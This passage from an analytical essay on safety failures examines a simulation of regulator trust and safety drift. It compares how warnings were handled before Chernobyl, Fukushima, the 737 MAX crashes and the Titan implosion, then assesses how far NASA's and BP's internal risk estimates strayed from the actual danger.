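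In the cooperation loop, both sides see fewer failures and conclude that the risk has fallen. The regulator trusts the operator more and agrees to thinner safety margins, for example by allowing later maintenance. The model calls this margin *prevention capacity*. With the model's standard settings, it moves gradually towards

*C*\* = 1 − 0.5 × (*T*/0.8)

where *T* is the regulator's trust. At the starting trust of 0.1, *C*\* is 0.94. When trust reaches 0.8, *C*\* is only 0.5.

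Meanwhile, the operator keeps trying to raise productivity, and the safety of its daily practice, *O*, declines. This is the drift loop.

Another loop slows updates to the industry's safety standards, *I*, when failures are rare. The model sets the update time, in months, at 12 divided by the number of common failures per month. An update therefore takes a year if there is one failure a month, but ten years if there is one every ten months. In that time, the standards go out of date as equipment and its uses change.

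The gap between ideal and actual safety is

*G* = 1 − *O* × *I*

The gap is 0.51 when practice and standards are both at 0.7, and it widens to 0.75 when both fall to 0.5. The likelihood of a disaster, *L*, follows the gap with a delay. A disaster occurs when *L* exceeds the prevention capacity, *C*, and its size depends on the difference between them.

The last loop is whistleblowing. When the gap passes 0.72, someone inside the operator goes public, which raises the perceived risk and leads the industry to re-examine its practices. In the standard run this happens around month 52, too late to prevent a disaster around month 63. Reforms follow the disaster, and their effects slowly fade.

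The modellers changed each constant by 10% in both directions. Only about a dozen had much effect on the disaster, and it still occurred in all 24 runs that varied these. Preventing it during the ten simulated years took larger changes. Reducing the normal level of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.3 was enough, but starting with perfect safety only delayed the disaster. Doubling the effect of engineers' learning on industry standards narrowly avoided it, with prevention capacity at 0.45 and the likelihood at 0.43 at the end of the run.

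Whistleblowing could also prevent the disaster if people spoke out once the gap passed 0.56, but this took six rounds in ten years. Each round led to only modest reform, and trust stayed high enough for the safety margin to keep shrinking. Combining moderately earlier whistleblowing with much less cooperation and better standards took only one round, near the end.

The modellers chose the values of the 43 parameters, partly so that the simulation would resemble cases like Alaska's. Its numbers therefore don't estimate how often real disasters happen, and a disaster in month 63 cannot confirm the theory. The model also leaves out luck, whereas a real airline can fly for years with a worn part or crash after a single mistake. The simulation is more useful as a check on the reasoning, because it shows that these loops can produce a disaster without *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator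 serves the industry it should be controlling. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a regulator has become too cooperative or has been captured, as it was with the FAA and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

The whistleblowing loop fits less well with the rest of this view. It assumes that someone inside has seen the gap and kept quiet, which resembles organisational silence. If Dekker is right about Alaska, the mechanics saw only normal work and had nothing to reveal, and protecting whistleblowers does not help in such cases.

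### Who benefits from a check that finds nothing

Probative blindness can explain how a company spends heavily on safety, hides nothing and is still badly wrong about its risk. Suppression does not easily explain such a case, because the company's private records are as reassuring as its public ones. An independent reporting channel would not help much, because it would carry the same clean results.

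A manager who wants no problems found can choose a weak check, which leaves no bad result to bury. Choosing a check because it is weak is therefore a form of suppression. A company can also end up with weak checks without anyone intending it. If it keeps rehiring the auditors who cause the least trouble, it may eventually have only lenient ones, and its managers may sincerely believe that audit results are improving.

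People can also weaken a check after it has found a problem. Druin Burch, in a column for *The Spectator*, repeats a *Sunday Times* story that NHS England, which runs England's health service, suppressed damaging reports from national audits of medical care that it funds. Burch writes that the auditors are not allowed to make recommendations to hospitals where they find problems, or to contact the media. If these allegations are true, the audits may reassure patients while hospitals hear less of what the auditors found.

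To tell whether a check was deliberately weak, an investigator would need to know who chose it and what alternatives they had. On Deepwater Horizon, a team was waiting on the rig to run a cement bond log, another method of examining the cement, but flew back to shore after a decision to rely on the pressure tests alone. That decision followed an existing decision tree, which Rae and Alexander consider too general for the conditions in the well. The use of a standing rule is some evidence against a last-minute wish to avoid bad news, but it does not explain why the people who wrote the rule had made the extra test optional.

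## Were the dangers known and hidden? Four accidents compared

A rule that makes a test optional is weak evidence of what its writers feared. Investigators of some other accidents found more direct evidence, such as dated warnings, recorded meetings and private messages. This section compares four accidents with unusually full records: the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, and the implosion of the submersible Titan in 2023.

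Four questions apply to each accident: when someone found the danger, who blocked the finding and how, what the people in charge then believed, and whether burying one finding made it easier to bury another.

### Chernobyl: a warning sent out and forgotten

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its backup power supply. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts blamed an improbable series of mistakes by the operators. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this plausible. They later shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), partly because of a new report by a Soviet commission.

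The reactor was an RBMK, a water-cooled Soviet design. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that sustained the chain reaction. Steam absorbed fewer, so in some conditions a rise in power produced more steam, which raised the power further.

Operators controlled the reaction with neutron-absorbing rods that had a design flaw. A length of graphite hung below the absorber in each rod. When operators raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. The reaction near the bottom of the core could therefore speed up before the absorber got there. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

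This danger depended on the *operating reactivity margin*, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorber still inside the core. Researchers calculated after the accident that an emergency shutdown would have strongly slowed the reaction with a margin of about 30 rods, but would have sped it up for the first eight seconds with a margin of 7. On the night of the test, the operators had raised nearly all the rods when they pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the power surged.

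Engineers had known about the flaw for more than two years when Chernobyl's unit 4 exploded. They found it in November and December 1983, while starting up that reactor and one at Ignalina in Lithuania. The reactor design's scientific supervisors, at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, warned that an emergency shutdown from half power might speed up the reaction. They thought a fuller analysis would probably uncover other dangerous situations. In 1984 the chief design organisation told every plant with an RBMK that it intended to stop operators from fully raising more than 150 of the rods. It never imposed the limit or corrected the rods, and the IAEA's advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

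The designers told at least the plant managements about this defect, which complicates Chernov's account that the developers kept the reactor's defects secret. But nobody changed the operating procedures or explained the danger to the staff who ran the reactors. According to the IAEA's advisers, many people believed that the conditions in which the defect mattered would never arise.

Something similar had happened after a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, which had the first RBMK. In retrospect, that accident showed that a local surge in the reaction could damage the core. Plants under different organisations exchanged little information, so the operators at Chernobyl never learned what had caused it. They did receive a new rule, which, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, required them to get the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26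 rods and to shut down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to keep the power even across the core. The reactor's documentation contained no warning that at a low margin the shutdown system could speed up the reaction instead of stopping it.

The operators therefore had a limit but had not been told the main reason for it. They also could not easily check whether they were within it, because the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. They broke the limit on the night of the test, and had done so for several hours the day before.

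The designers' beliefs are less clear, and the Soviet commission contradicted itself about them. In one passage, it inferred that the designers could not have fully understood how badly the shutdown system would behave at a low margin, because otherwise they would hardly have relied on a written rule. In another, it said they had realised the full extent of the danger and had not told the operators. The first version has more support, because the designers had no calculations for the reactor's behaviour below half power. They also expected a loss of cooling water to shut the reactor down, whereas later calculations showed a runaway reaction. They apparently knew that the flaw existed but not how large its effect could be.

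Some evidence suggests that an early omission made later ones easier. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety regulations and to get the regulator's approval. The safety report for Chernobyl's units 3 and 4 listed none, although the commission later found many. Since the reactor officially had no violations, nobody drew up measures to compensate for the actual ones, and the operating instructions described a safer machine than the one that existed. The regulator that approved the report in 1975 was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. A similarly contaminated record misled the bus company's consultant. But nobody has established that the people who wrote the Chernobyl report knew about the violations they left out.

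The evidence of concealment is much stronger for the months after the explosion. By early June 1986, reports to the Soviet government's own inquiry had identified design defects that the delegates left out of their papers for Vienna. The delegates did admit that steam could raise the reactor's power, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but Soviet experts did not acknowledge the flaw in the rods until 1987. Nikolai Shteynberg, who chaired the later commission, told Nuclear Engineering International that managers at the design bureau and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give the commission the data recorded by the reactor's instruments. People who had left a known flaw uncorrected had an obvious reason to hide it once it had contributed to a disaster, so liability probably played a part in the concealment, though it cannot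 explain the disaster itself.

The operators' share of the blame is still disputed. The IAEA's advisers withdrew several of their 1986 accusations, including the claim that a rule had forbidden operation at such low power. They still criticised the staff for improvising changes to the test when they could not reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that even the revised account was wrong. The advisers thought the slowing cooling pumps had at least partly caused the accident. Dyatlov replied that the water flow fell by only 10% over 36 seconds, and that the automatic controls coped without any rise in power. If he was right, the attempt to shut the reactor down started the runaway.

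In July 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, its chief engineer and Dyatlov to ten years each in a labour camp. It tried nobody from the design institutes. The verdict came years before Shteynberg's commission reported, so it is poor evidence about who had known of the danger.

### Fukushima: an estimate that needed more study

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had a proven history of hiding findings. In 2000 a former inspector for General Electric, the American company that had supplied some of its reactors, told the Japanese government that TEPCO had concealed damage to reactor parts. Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, made the affair public in August 2002 and listed 29 suspected cases of false inspection or repair records at three plants, going back to the 1980s. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned,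 and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. In 2007 it disclosed many more falsified records.

The important finding before the 2011 Fukushima accident was an estimate of how high a tsunami could reach. In July 2002, a government panel of earthquake experts judged that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO had prepared the plant for waves of 5.7 metres. In March 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary applied the panel's judgement to the site and calculated a maximum of 15.7 metres. The main reactor buildings stood on ground only 10 metres above the sea.

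Engineers presented this result to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, in June 2008. In July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method before TEPCO committed to new defences. The study was still going on when TEPCO first gave the figure to the regulator, on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site to a height of up to about 15 metres and knocked out nearly all its power, and three reactors melted down.

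Within about three months, the higher estimate had reached a manager with the power to act on it, so nobody buried it inside the company. But TEPCO didn't share it outside the company for almost three years. In 2009 it gave the regulator only a lower estimate of about 9 metres, based on a ninth-century earthquake. However, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that both TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut off all electricity at the plant. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO.

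Muto argued in his defence that the panel's judgement was too uncertain to build on and that asking outside experts was responsible. Courts have disagreed about how reasonable this was. The Tokyo District Court acquitted him and two other former executives of professional negligence in September 2019, and the Supreme Court ended the criminal case in March 2025 without a conviction. In a shareholder lawsuit, the same district court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but a higher court overturned the order in June 2025. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable. It reasoned that a seawall based on the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which came from a much larger earthquake and struck the site from other directions.

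These rulings concern what the law required of people who had the estimate, and they do not show that the estimate was unknown. Someone could be acquitted even if their sincere belief was also convenient. A request for more study is therefore hard to interpret, because a careful engineer would make one if the number was doubtful, and a manager would make one to avoid paying for a seawall.

The falsified inspections do not appear to have made the later delay easier. Different people handled the two matters, and the company's most senior leaders had lost their posts over the scandal in between. TEPCO's 2012 review described a more indirect connection. It acknowledged a fear that adding safety measures would suggest to local residents that the existing plants were unsafe, and might help people who were suing to close them. This resembles the liability mechanism, but the company was protecting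 past reassurances rather than a past concealment. An organisation that has always insisted its plant is safe may find it hard to accept a new warning, even if it has never hidden one.

### The 737 MAX: a misstatement left uncorrected

Barkett and colleagues trace the 737 MAX to competition with the Airbus A320neo. Boeing modified its existing 737, which was faster than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. At first MCAS was a minor system for rare, steep manoeuvres. Boeing later gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor. It judged each change acceptable, much as NASA's engineers had done with the O-rings on Challenger.

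On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading from that sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. The same sequence killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019.

People at Boeing had seen signs of the danger years earlier. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who checked the aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), known as *authorised representatives*, knew of this test but did not tell the FAA.

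This arrangement weakened a channel that should have been independent. According to Barkett and colleagues, authorised representatives did much of the safety and certification work that the FAA nominally oversaw, and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. The FAA had come to trust Boeing after decades of mostly successful cooperation, as a regulator comes to trust an operator in the confidence trap.

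Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because he believed it would operate only in extreme conditions. In November 2016 he found in a simulator that it also operated at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither of them told the FAA. The FAA's training specialists left MCAS out of their final report, and most pilots first heard of it after the Lion Air crash.

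If this account is right, it is the clearest example in the four cases of one act leading to another. Forkner's original statement was an honest mistake. Correcting it would have exposed the mistake and might have led the FAA to demand the simulator training that Boeing wanted to avoid. The executives in Schrand and Zechman's study faced a similar choice when the profits they had optimistically expected did not arrive.

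In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The admission was part of an agreement that postponed its prosecution and required it to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines and victims' families. But in March 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two, Forkner, of fraud. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about the wider role of MCAS, and that the company was using him as a scapegoat. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the agreement, and a judge rejected the guilty plea that followed. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the criminal charge at the government's request. Boeing's admission was therefore never tested at trial, and the company had good reason to blame two employees rather than its management.

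Barkett and colleagues present the MAX as a case of drift that required no deliberate wrongdoing. That explanation fits the gradual expansion of MCAS well, but it is harder to apply to the statement about training, which somebody at Boeing knew was false well before the first crash.

The FAA's conduct between the crashes was different again. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a correction to MCAS, the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to a false activation, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Spread over several decades, 15 crashes implied a fairly small chance of one in the next few months, and the FAA took that known risk. The public did not learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing in December 2019, but nobody had kept it from the officials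 who had to decide.

### Titan: a company that could no longer read its own data

OceanGate, an American company led by its co-founder Stockton Rush, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Its submersible, the Titan, had a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end, rather than the spherical steel or titanium hull usually used at such depths. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, OceanGate never confirmed that the finished cylinder was as strong as assumed in the design, so it did not know how many dives the hull would survive. The Titan imploded on its way down on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and four other people.

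The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes warnings that began more than five years before the Titan imploded. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first Titan and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. In his *Quality Inspection Report*, he noted that workers had glued one of the titanium segments to the carbon fibre before delivery, so he could not examine the surface where they met. He asked for tests of the joint that would not damage it.

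The next day, at a two-hour meeting that Rush recorded, Lochridge argued for more hull testing. Rush told the others that Lochridge's view of the correct way to do things was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". The company fired Lochridge four days later.

In February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that protects workers who report dangers at sea. OceanGate sued him in June for sharing confidential information. The agency's investigator had a large backlog and never started on the case, and the investigator's email about it did not reach the Coast Guard official he sent it to. In December Lochridge withdrew the complaint because of the strain on him and his wife. The Coast Guard called the episode a missed opportunity for the government to step in before OceanGate tested its first hull at depth.

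The first hull soon showed signs of damage. In April 2019 the owner of another submersible joined a dive to 3,760 metres and heard sounds like gunshots. He wrote to Rush that the sounds suggested a defect in one part of the hull. OceanGate's director of engineering also refused to approve dives to the Titanic. On 29 May a pilot shone a torch behind the hull's inner lining and found a crack about four feet long.

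The company took that hull out of service but did not tell its customers or any authority about the crack. It told customers it had cancelled the summer's expedition because a support ship's operator had withdrawn. The ship did present real difficulties, but the cracked hull could not have reached the Titanic anyway. A former intern told investigators that employees had instructions to keep the crack secret. In July the company fired the director of engineering, who said Rush had told him that one of them had to go.

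At this stage OceanGate was deceiving other people but still knew the truth, and it built a new hull. It tested that hull on only 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking passengers to the Titanic. It also continued the dive numbering from the scrapped hull, so that hull's 49 dives counted towards the Titan's record. The Coast Guard concluded that OceanGate did this to mislead passengers.

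The new hull carried acoustic sensors to detect breaking fibres and strain gauges to measure how far the hull deformed. In July 2022, as the Titan neared the surface at the end of dive 80, the people inside and others in a small boat heard a loud bang. Several acoustic sensors recorded a sharp peak, and the readings from some strain gauges shifted in the same fraction of a second. The Coast Guard thinks layers of carbon fibre had separated.

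On earlier dives, the strain at one group of gauges had increased in a straight line as the submersible went deeper. On the next three dives, the line bent at depths of less than 500 metres, which meant the hull was responding differently to pressure. OceanGate had the readings it needed to notice this, but it plotted the strain against time, and the change did not stand out on those graphs. Investigators plotted the same readings against depth and saw it immediately.

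The director of engineering, who had replaced the one fired in 2019, noticed a shift in a few sensors and reported it to Rush. Rush decided that the hull had probably moved in its frame and that nobody needed to investigate further. A quick inspection found nothing, but it had little chance of finding damage because a coating on the outside and the lining on the inside hid most of the hull. When a contractor passed on the passengers' worries about the bang, along with other safety concerns, one of the company's directors told her she had a "bad attitude". OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended.

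Investigators describe this failure differently. The NTSB (2025) listed the flawed analysis of the sensor data among the safety problems. It concluded, as quoted by the German broadcaster DW, that the company "was unaware that the Titan was damaged" and did not know that the vessel needed to come out of service at once. The Coast Guard attributed the failure to negligence and described a "toxic" culture in which the company used dismissals to discourage complaints. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada placed more weight on the company's structure, power dynamics and psychological factors.

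These descriptions are compatible. OceanGate did not know that its hull was damaged, because Rush had declined to find out. He was piloting the Titan when it imploded, which is very strong evidence that he sincerely believed it was safe. He had also invested his money and reputation in the project and spent years making promises to customers. Bénabou's model predicts denial under these conditions, although overconfidence alone could have led to the same decisions.

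No criminal court will rule on Rush's conduct. According to the Associated Press (2025), the Coast Guard found that he might have faced criminal charges had he survived. US law also bars the board's findings as evidence in civil lawsuits, so those courts have to establish the facts themselves.

The Coast Guard thinks the early dismissals made the later mistake easier. It inferred that firing Lochridge taught the remaining managers to stifle opposing views, and it found that the company lost expertise as people resigned or were dismissed. By dive 80, none of the people on the ship with the authority to judge the Titan's safety knew enough engineering to interpret the strain readings. By 2023, OceanGate had no director of engineering.

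Another possible explanation is that Rush was stubborn enough to overrule each warning regardless of what had happened to the one before, so that no ignored finding caused the next. Morrison and Milliken's account would also predict that staff fell silent, but they did not. A year after Lochridge left, the pilot who found the crack reported it at once, and people were still raising concerns in 2022. However, the group left to check whether those concerns were right had changed.

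### Comparing the cases

The table treats the two Titan hulls separately, because OceanGate understood what had happened to the first but not to the second.

| Case | The finding | What stopped it | What those in charge believed | Did one burial make the next easier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | In 1983, tests showed that a shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction | Designers told the plants but never imposed a limit or corrected the rods | The dangerous conditions would not arise | Not shown before the accident, likely after it |
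| Fukushima | In 2008, TEPCO's subsidiary calculated a 15.7-metre tsunami | A manager asked for more study, and the regulator heard in March 2011 | The estimate was too uncertain to act on, by the executives' account | No good evidence |
| 737 MAX | By 2016, simulator sessions had shown how MCAS could behave | Boeing employees did not tell the FAA | Pilots would respond in time | Probably once, but a jury acquitted the main suspect |
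| Titan, first hull | Lochridge's report in 2018 and the crack in 2019 | Rush fired critics, and the company hid the crack from customers | Rush rejected the report but accepted that the crack was real | Possibly |
| Titan, second hull | In 2022, sensor readings changed after dive 80 | Nobody analysed the readings properly | The hull had moved in its frame | Possibly, through the loss of people who could have read them |

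The evidence of suppression is strong for TEPCO's inspection records, OceanGate's silence about the crack and the Soviet account given at Vienna. Boeing's admission is also good evidence, though less secure after Forkner's acquittal. In all four cases, the people deceived were mainly outsiders, such as regulators, customers and foreign experts. There is much weaker evidence that subordinates kept the decisive finding from their own leaders. Muto received the tsunami estimate, Rush received both Lochridge's report and the news about dive 80, and the RBMK's designers had the test results from Ignalina, but they all discounted these findings.

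Only parts of the Chernobyl and Titan cases fit the view that burying findings destroys an organisation's knowledge. The operators at Chernobyl worked from instructions that left out their reactor's most dangerous property, and OceanGate ended up unable to tell that Titan's hull was failing.

An organisation can keep every finding on file and still lose the ability to use it. At Chernobyl, the rule about the rods survived, but the reason for it never reached the people who had to obey it. At OceanGate, the sensors kept recording, but the company had driven away people who might have questioned what the readings meant. Neither organisation lost a fact by hiding it until everyone forgot, and better record-keeping alone would not have solved either problem.

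The evidence that buried findings accumulate is even weaker. It rests mostly on Forkner's uncorrected statement and the departures from OceanGate, and both have other plausible explanations. It also comes only from organisations that had a disaster.

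## How far internal risk estimates have strayed from the actual danger

Most organisations never put a number on their overall risk, so it is hard to tell how much they have underestimated it. NASA, the oil company BP and the bank JPMorgan are exceptions, because all three relied on figures that we can compare with later evidence.

Missing findings can make an internal risk estimate wrong, but so can putting complete findings into a bad model or accurately measuring the wrong thing. Better reporting corrects only the errors that come from missing findings.

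### Falling reports and a constant danger

If problems occur in a share *p* of an organisation's tests, and a share *r* of those problems is reported, the record shows a problem rate of only *p* × *r*. The illustration below uses made-up numbers, with 100 tests in each period and *p* always at 10%.

| Period | Actual problems | Reporting rate | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
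| 2 | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 1 |

A director who sees only the last column will think the organisation has become much safer, just as the bus company's owner mistook a drop in reported brake faults for better maintenance. Reports can fall even while the danger grows. If *p* doubled to 20% and *r* fell from 90% to 30%, reports would drop from 9 to 6.

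Many combinations of *p* and *r* give the same product, so the director cannot work out either one from more data of the same kind. A second, independent list of problems would help, because its overlap with the first gives some idea of how many problems are missing from both.

### What silence and past success are worth

Now suppose the director thinks there is an even chance that a plant has a serious hazard, and hears nothing. If nobody reports hazards that do not exist, the chance that there is one is now

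(1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)

If 90% of problems are reported, silence lowers the chance that a problem exists from 50% to 9%, but if only 10% are reported, it lowers the chance only to 47%. A director who assumes the higher rate when the lower one is true will therefore feel much safer after learning almost nothing.

Silence from several people is stronger evidence of safety than silence from one only if each could have reported a hazard separately. If a hazard is 50% likely at first, and five employees would each know of it and have an independent 10% chance of reporting it, silence from all five lowers the likelihood to 37%. If all five instead report to one manager, who passes on 10% of hazards, silence from the manager lowers it only to 47%.

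A record of success is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. Before Challenger's last launch, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the chance of a loss on each flight is *f*, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *f*)²⁴, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 12%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore excluded only loss rates above about 12%, or one in every eight or nine flights.

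The shuttle's record of 24 safe flights was almost useless for choosing between the lower risk estimates. If the chance of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, all 24 flights would succeed 79% of the time. If it was 1 in 100,000, they would nearly always succeed. Someone who started out thinking these two estimates equally likely should have raised the probability of the lower one to only 56% after the 24 flights.

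Calling all 24 flights successes also discarded information. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists booster seal problems on 14 of them. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman pointed out that a vehicle with a substantial chance of failure should show faults and near failures within a reasonable number of flights, and that the shuttle had done so.

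### The shuttle: 1 in 100,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of shuttle operations, gave the official estimate from before Challenger as 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

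The engineers disagreed among themselves too. Feynman reports that engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, put the chance of the engines causing a failure at 1 in 10,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable, and NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000. So the shuttle's dangers were not equally obvious to everyone who worked on the hardware.

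A study of what might happen if a shuttle crashed while carrying Galileo, a plutonium-powered space probe, partly explains the low official figures. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the study found solid-fuel boosters had historically failed on about 1 launch in 40. NASA chose instead to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The US Air Force objected that the study had collected failure data and then disregarded it, apparently at the sponsor's direction.

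NASA argued that the record of unmanned rockets did not apply to the shuttle. Officials wrote that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The study included the failure rate, so this finding was not missing. Jones also describes an earlier decision that counts as suppression in the sense used here. During the Apollo programme, a NASA analysis put the chance of success at less than 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo then lost no astronauts in space, which gave NASA an honest reason, as well as a political one, to distrust these calculations.

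Jones considers the end of risk analysis the fundamental cause of the Challenger accident, because it let the shuttle's designers accept dangers they had not measured, such as the lack of an escape system. This is plausible but hard to prove, because Jones also describes strong political pressure to make launches cheap, which might have led to the same design even with a full analysis.

NASA later estimated what the shuttle's risk had really been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, applied the agency's latest risk model and the lessons of 30 years of flights to the shuttle as it was at earlier dates. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, reproduce the results, which put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*,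 quotes a news report that gave slightly different figures: 1 in 9 for the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end of the programme.

If these figures are right, even the engineers who said 1 in 100 underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten. NASA had also been lucky to complete the first 24 flights safely, since with a 1-in-10 chance of loss on each flight, it had only about an 8% chance of doing so.

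### How much of the gap was honest ignorance?

A reconstruction made after two accidents uses knowledge that nobody had in 1986. John Shannon, the shuttle programme's manager in 2011, said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. Benjamin and colleagues tried to allow for this by recalculating the risk without the lessons of Challenger and Columbia. They concluded that the actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown.

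The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of about 10,000. A careful analysis would have given about 1 in 50, which is too low by a factor of 5. The remaining factor of 2,000 is the gap between that analysis and the managers' estimate. These figures are rough because they depend on a hypothetical analysis and an uncertain reconstruction, but even if either were off by several times, honest ignorance would still explain little of the managers' error.

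It is fairly normal for a new technology to fail five times as often in its early use as its known dangers alone would cause it to. Benjamin and colleagues compared these two rates for several rockets. The ratio was about 3 for the American Atlas and 10 for the Soviet Soyuz family. It was about 1 for the Delta because its designers had already replaced the parts that failed on its predecessor.

The first full study of reactor risk, which covered American nuclear plants, predicted one core-melt accident in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Worldwide, there were three in about 15,000 years of operation, four times the predicted rate. The comparison is inexact because it includes Chernobyl, whose design the study did not cover, and counts Fukushima once although three reactors melted down there. Even if the estimate was several times too low, that is weak evidence that anyone hid anything.

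NASA revived risk analysis after Challenger, which made the errors in its estimates much smaller. Benjamin and colleagues list a 1998 risk estimate of 1 in 234, five years before Columbia broke up. NASA raised its estimate again after that accident. A spokesman told The New York Times (2005) that the agency now better understood the shuttle's workings and limitations.

By 2009 the estimated risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 85 per flight. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues considered this a good match for the historical rate of about 1 in 65, based on two losses in the 129 flights up to then. This comparison is a weak test of the estimate, because the historical rate averages the dangerous early flights with the safer later ones.

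NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses. If the risk had really been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The 95% confidence interval for the average risk per flight is wide, from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19.

Hamlin found that the risk of flying the shuttle hardly fell during the first 25 flights, and dropped substantially only after events such as the two accidents had exposed its main causes. Benjamin and colleagues report that the risk rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the shuttle.

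### Texas City: a good figure for a different danger

BP's managers at Texas City had a figure that may have been roughly accurate, but it measured the wrong danger. On 23 March 2005, operators at the refinery overfilled a tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) distinguishes *personal safety*, which concerns accidents such as falls, from *process safety*, which concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP judged its refineries mainly by their injury rates, in which a death counted the same as any other recorded injury. In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told the head of the company's refining business that their injury rate was the "best ever". But leaks and other releases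 there rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

BP's safety records were also incomplete. The same vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three were in no BP database, and staff had recorded the other five as environmental releases. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents, according to the report's detailed chapters, although the summary says that nobody investigated any of them. Operators had not reported that the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 warned that people were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences".

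Yet plenty of bad news reached senior managers. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's managers presented the main results to two BP vice-presidents in February 2005. According to the safety plan, dated 15 March, someone would probably be killed at the site in the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

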